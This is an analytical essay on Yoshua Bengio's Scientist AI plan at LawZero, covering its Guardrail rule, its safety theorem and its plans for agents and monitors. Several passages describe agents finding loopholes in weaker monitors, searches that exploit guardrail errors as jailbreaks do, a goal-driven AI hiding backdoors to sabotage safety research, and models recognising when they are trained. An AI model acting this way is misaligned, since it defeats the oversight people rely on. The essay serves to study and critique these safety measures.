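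The July paper also states the rule mathematically. If the labels of two futures that the prior treats as equally likely are swapped, the training process must behave exactly as before, apart from the swap. A process that favoured Predictors for bringing about one of those futures would fail this condition. Bengio and colleagues say the condition is strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour alone.

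### The Guardrail

A Predictor with no preferences will not refuse to answer, so the scaffold has to do the refusing. Designers describe a harmful event in ordinary language, and the Guardrail has the Predictor estimate the probability of that event if the scaffold releases an answer and if it withholds it. It then compares the two on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

rise in harm = log-odds if released − log-odds if withheld

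The Guardrail withholds the answer if the rise in harm reaches a threshold set by the designers. It counts a fall in harm as a rise of zero.

Suppose someone asks what dose of C would kill an adult, and the harmful event is that somebody uses C to poison another person. The Predictor estimates the probability of this at 2% if the scaffold releases the answer and 1% if it does not. Releasing the answer therefore raises the log-odds from −4.60 to −3.89, or by about 0.70. The scaffold would block the answer if the threshold were 0.5 but release it if the threshold were 1. If the question comes from a hospital's poison unit, the probability might be 1% either way, so the log-odds would not rise and the scaffold would release the answer.

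Because the Guardrail compares releasing an answer with refusing to, it doesn't count harm that would have happened anyway. The log-odds scale makes it sensitive to proportional increases in rare harms, which has some odd results. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million (a rise of 0.69), but allow one that raises the risk from 50% to 60% (a rise of 0.41). Bengio and colleagues limit how extreme a probability can be in these calculations, which could prevent the first result if the minimum probability is high enough. To block the second answer, the designers would need a lower threshold.

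The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. This assumption can fail, for example when a doctor needs an antidote, and the July paper says such situations need separate analysis.

Designers do not have to define harm with a formula, which Bengio considers impossible for anything involving people and society. He told 80,000 Hours that when a description of harm can be read in several ways, the Predictor's answer should reflect all of them. If a request is harmful under only some of those readings, the Predictor would give an uncertain answer, and the Guardrail would probably reject the request.

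### From a guardrail to an agent

LawZero intends to use the system first to monitor other companies' agents. If an agent at a drug company proposed giving C to volunteers, the Guardrail would estimate the harm and could block the plan. This requires a good prediction but no goals. Bengio compares the Guardrail to a prison guard, who has to be honest even if the prisoner is not.

The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail in the near term and train a Predictor from scratch later. This early guardrail would start with whatever human drives its base model had absorbed.

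Scientist AI could also help with scientific research. The Predictor leaves C at 36%, but researchers would want to be more certain. They could have a separate program look for the experiment most likely to reduce the uncertainty, perhaps a repeat of the manufacturer's study at higher doses. The Guardrail would check the proposal for danger, and people would carry it out. Bengio and colleagues also hoped that such a system could help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An AI with its own goals might sabotage that work, for instance by hiding a backdoor in the code it wrote.

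The third use is to build an agent out of the Predictor. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues treated this mostly as a danger. A user could keep asking the system how to reach some goal, carry out its suggestions and feed the results back to it. They mentioned only briefly that an agent built this way, with guardrails, might be a good starting point for safer agents.

By April 2026, Bengio's plan included offering companies an agent, since that is what they want. He told 80,000 Hours that his talks had focused heavily on non-agentic predictors and that his communication "could have been better". For each possible action, the Predictor would estimate how likely that action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and the system would use these estimates to choose what to do.

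A search for actions that pass the check may find ones that the Guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, much as users find jailbreaks. Bengio has two responses. The Predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the system can reject an action when the harm estimate is unreliable. And LawZero would train the choice of actions and the judgement of harm together in one network, to keep the choice of actions from exploiting weaknesses in the judgement of harm.

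Scientist AI is therefore non-agentic only in a limited sense. The Predictor should have no goals of its own. The user supplies the goal, and the scaffold turns predictions into actions. The July paper says the resulting system may be an agent. The term "non-agentic" fits the planned agent less well, because the same network would help choose the actions, and the July paper's safety argument covers only the Predictor.

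## Does the safety argument hold, and can the system be built in time?

Under consequence invariance, training does not reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, but Bengio and his colleagues try to show in their July 2026 paper that this is very unlikely.

### What the theorem proves

They call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its Guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit the designers have set. The comparison is with a system that refuses every question. Their central result, Theorem 5.26, is that at every step of training:

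chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on the training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when a network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band.

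If R_shell is one in a million and training can multiply the share by at most a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a thousand. If training can multiply it by a million, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability is higher than 1.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose training ends in one band 30% of the time and in a second band the other 70%. If at most 0.1% of the trained Predictors in each band are dangerous, the overall chance of getting a dangerous one is at most 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.1%. The same calculation works for any number of bands.

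The theorem is correct, but how much reassurance it offers depends on two numbers, C_bad and R_shell. The formal condition requires C_bad to be finite, which still allows it to be enormous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

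The theorem therefore doesn't support any particular figure, including the "99.999% basically" that Bengio gave 80,000 Hours as the scale of safety he was proposing. He also overstated the guarantee there when he said it covers anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. A random network can't write a sentence, yet training reliably produces networks that can. The rarity of a behaviour before training is reassuring only if training doesn't tend to produce that behaviour, which is why the theorem needs C_bad.

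The case for a small C_bad comes from consequence invariance. If training rewarded Predictors for bringing something about, it would in effect search for the ones that could do it. Without that reward, the share of Predictors that are dangerous can rise only if being dangerous happens to go along with something that helps a network fit the data. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning, but it removes one cause of a large C_bad without limiting the others. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the signals that training responds to can predict which Predictors are dangerous.

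### Ten thousand errors, or one

The paper's main illustration is a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were well at the start. Bengio and colleagues assume that this would take a long period of gradual influence, with the Guardrail wrongly approving 100 important messages to each of 100 users. That makes 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is:

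0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Their appendix instead gives a geometric argument, which treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every question it could answer. Predictors with similar loss have arrows of similar length, and a dangerous one has an arrow that points unusually far towards the few questions that matter for the harm.

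If 10,000 questions out of a billion matter, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, then on average 0.001% of the squared error falls on those questions. By the appendix's formula, the chance that at least 1% falls on them is below 10^−12,000,000.

Real networks do not spread their errors so evenly, because a network uses the same weights for every question and one fault can distort thousands of related answers. Suppose that one Predictor in a thousand treats any encouraging message as harmless, and so approves all 10,000 bad ones. R_shell is then at least one in a thousand, however rare the other routes to disaster are. A C_bad of 10 would allow a 1% chance of a dangerous Predictor, and a C_bad of 1,000 would allow a 100% chance, which makes the bound useless.

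According to the appendix, the logarithm of C_bad is expected to grow at most in proportion to the number of coordinated errors. If the logarithm equalled that number, 10,000 errors would make C_bad e^10,000, or about 10^4,343. A value that large would hardly matter if the share were 10^−20,000, but it would defeat the argument if the share were one in a thousand. The argument therefore depends on whether dangerous errors need separate coincidences.

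Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by requiring training to include a meaningful share of questions about harm. A fault that spoils thousands of those answers should then raise the loss, and training should correct it. This works for faults that show up often in training, but one confined to an unusual kind of conversation might barely affect the loss. They acknowledge this weakness in the appendix, where they say dangerous errors may not be rare if they lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes to a Predictor that hardly affect its training loss.

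For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper has a simpler result that doesn't use C_bad. With enough training, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior would be safe behind the Guardrail, the Predictor eventually will be too. But training always stops at some point, and this result gives no assurance that the Predictor will be safe by then.

The fallback also assumes that many acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose the Guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5 or more, and the system releases 100 answers that each raise them by 0.1. If the effects add, the probability of harm rises from 0.01% to about 69%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

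### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers one danger, a Predictor that develops harmful goals or behaves as if it had them. Bengio and colleagues exclude human misuse of an honest Predictor and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also exclude agents built on top of the Predictor, interactions between Predictors, and deliberate attacks through prompts or training data.

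A less obvious gap is that the theorem's measure of harm depends on the posterior, meaning the probabilities inferred from the data, and not on what happens in the real world. If nothing in the data suggested that months of flattery can damage people, flattery would have a low probability of harm under the posterior, and a Predictor that flattered people would count as safe by the theorem's standard.

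The exclusion of agents matters most for LawZero's plans. In April, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics could give an agent the same guarantees. The July paper leaves this to future work. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agentic extensions as current research and calls the paper's result a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

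### Predictor or agent?

Critics of Scientist AI argue that there is no sharp line between predicting and acting. They give the example of a program that only rates chess moves, which looks like a pure predictor. If somebody always plays the move it rates highest, the program becomes a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed.

The best reply is that training selects the two systems' answers differently. A system trained to win might give a false rating if that helped it win, whereas training only for accuracy doesn't reward false ratings. I find this convincing as a defence of the Predictor, but it moves the danger to whoever sets the goal and acts on the ratings, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

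A truthful answer can also be dangerous. Someone might ask how to cure a cancer when the most effective plan is to build a powerful AI agent and let it do the research. The Predictor could rate this plan highly without having any hidden goal. The design relies on the Guardrail to block such answers, which should work for a request to make a bomb, because the danger is familiar. But an agent nobody has built yet might do harm years later, in ways unlike anything in the data, so the Guardrail would be least reliable for the most dangerous answers.

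Another objection is that a system may have to act to learn what causes what. If patients who take compound C have more liver damage than others, C might be harmful, or doctors might prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already failing. More records of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, but an experiment that assigns C at random can.

Bengio replies that the Predictor doesn't have to run experiments itself. It can learn from records of what any person or machine tried and what happened next. When no such record exists, it can help people choose an experiment to run. This answers the claim that a Predictor can't learn about causes, but an agent that runs its own experiments may still learn faster. Wiblin raised a related worry, that a system trained this way might know a great deal but be bad at practical tasks such as using a web page. Bengio thought records of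 agents doing such tasks would be enough to teach it, but LawZero has not yet shown this.

### Beliefs the Predictor does not state

A network may represent something internally that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the task of getting the network to report it *eliciting latent knowledge*. The task is hard because training can only check answers against the data. Suppose a network has worked out that C is harmful, but most toxicologists think it is safe. If the data contain only what toxicologists wrote, a network that reports their opinion may score as well as one that reports its own conclusion.

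Scientist AI's factual wording is an attempt to solve this. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified statements in this wording would come mostly from mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs. Wiblin asked whether a habit learned from math and code would carry over to psychology or geopolitics. Bengio said that if it didn't, the Predictor would be unsure and give probabilities far from 0 and 1.

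That would be a safe way to fail, but the Predictor might also learn that in psychology "X is true" means roughly "careful experts would agree with X". It would then be confident and sometimes wrong, and its answers would look just like honest ones. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor learns the correct meaning, and they say this assumption needs testing. They propose paraphrasing and translating the same question to see whether the answers agree, and comparing answers about what is true with answers about what people claim.

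They say they have only partly solved the wider problem, since a network could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. They argue that the safety case doesn't need a full solution. A hidden planner inside the network would either show up in the Explainer's reasons or have to make many coordinated errors about harm, and the theorem implies that such errors are unlikely. But this argument depends on R_shell and C_bad, so it is no stronger than the case for those two numbers.

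### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has not published results from a working Scientist AI. In late November 2026, its research page listed one experimental paper, which tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers also switch off parts of a model's activity during training, so a model might be able to recognise that it is being trained. This is another reason to distrust tests of present systems, but it isn't evidence that Bengio's alternative works.

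LawZero has also not published an algorithm for contextualization. In April, Bengio said the software for it was one of the first things LawZero planned to release. He said engineers could decide whether the contents of a whole database count as verified, so nobody would have to check statements one at a time. He expected a small percentage of errors to make little difference.

He described two sets of experiments to 80,000 Hours:

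- LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch. It would compare each one with an ordinary open model of the same size, trained on the same data.
- It would also take a larger existing model, preferably one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and fine-tune it (continue its training) with the new objective and the rewritten data. If the method works, the model should deceive less as the fine-tuning goes on.

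The small models would be a fair test of the idea but could not compete with the leading systems. The fine-tuned models would be more capable, but they would lose the mathematical guarantee because they start from a network that has already learned to imitate people. The first useful version of Scientist AI is therefore likely to be one the theorem doesn't cover. Bengio thinks the fine-tuned models would "probably" be fine anyway.

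LawZero had already found by April that even a little fine-tuning, on any data, lowered the scores of most of the open models it tried on standard benchmarks. Bengio suspected that the models' developers had trained them too closely on those tests. The drop in scores makes it hard to show that Scientist AI training doesn't reduce a model's ability. LawZero could get around this by fine-tuning a second copy of each model on ordinary data and comparing the two.

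More resources have become available since then. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale, but didn't give an amount. Bengio thought a proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and AFP reported about that much in funding from Canada and Germany (CAN$300 million). He estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions, for which he needs companies, governments or much larger donors.

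### Will it come too late?

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). Bengio said in April that the agentic version might take years. Meanwhile, the leading companies keep releasing stronger agents, so the guardrail will have to evaluate agents stronger than those that existed when LawZero designed it.

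Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent smarter than its monitor could find a loophole in it. He was criticising today's small monitors, but the same problem applies to his own guardrail. He expects a guardrail to need less computing than the agent it watches, because predicting harm is a narrower job. This may be true of obvious harms, but recognising a harmful step in a long and clever plan could require understanding the plan about as well as the agent does. Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio agreed.

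A weaker guardrail could still be useful. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic was using its model Mythos to monitor Mythos, which makes little sense if the company doesn't trust Mythos. A judge built differently is less likely to share the agent's faults or take its side. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and controls on what the whole system can do. That role is more modest than the one Bengio has in mind, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

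Wiblin also asked whether safety researchers would do more good by improving the companies' existing methods. If those improvements cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would lower it by 40 percentage points, while eliminating the remaining risk would lower it by only 10. Bengio answered that people should do both, since his approach would cost a fraction of what the companies spend.

When Wiblin asked what LawZero could do in a race against time, Bengio volunteered that it might not be fast enough. He said it would be irrational not to try, given the stakes, and that he sees no better path. He also expects to move quickly, because Scientist AI can use the same kinds of neural network and most of the same training methods as existing models. He plans to release a rough guardrail early and use the time this gains to build something with stronger guarantees.

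This is a good argument for funding the work, but it gives little reason to expect the work to finish in time. An early guardrail gives LawZero more time only if companies install it and don't treat it as permission to go faster. Bengio has also asked companies not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation, a practice he called the "most crazy, dangerous bet". If they do it anyway, LawZero will have even less time.
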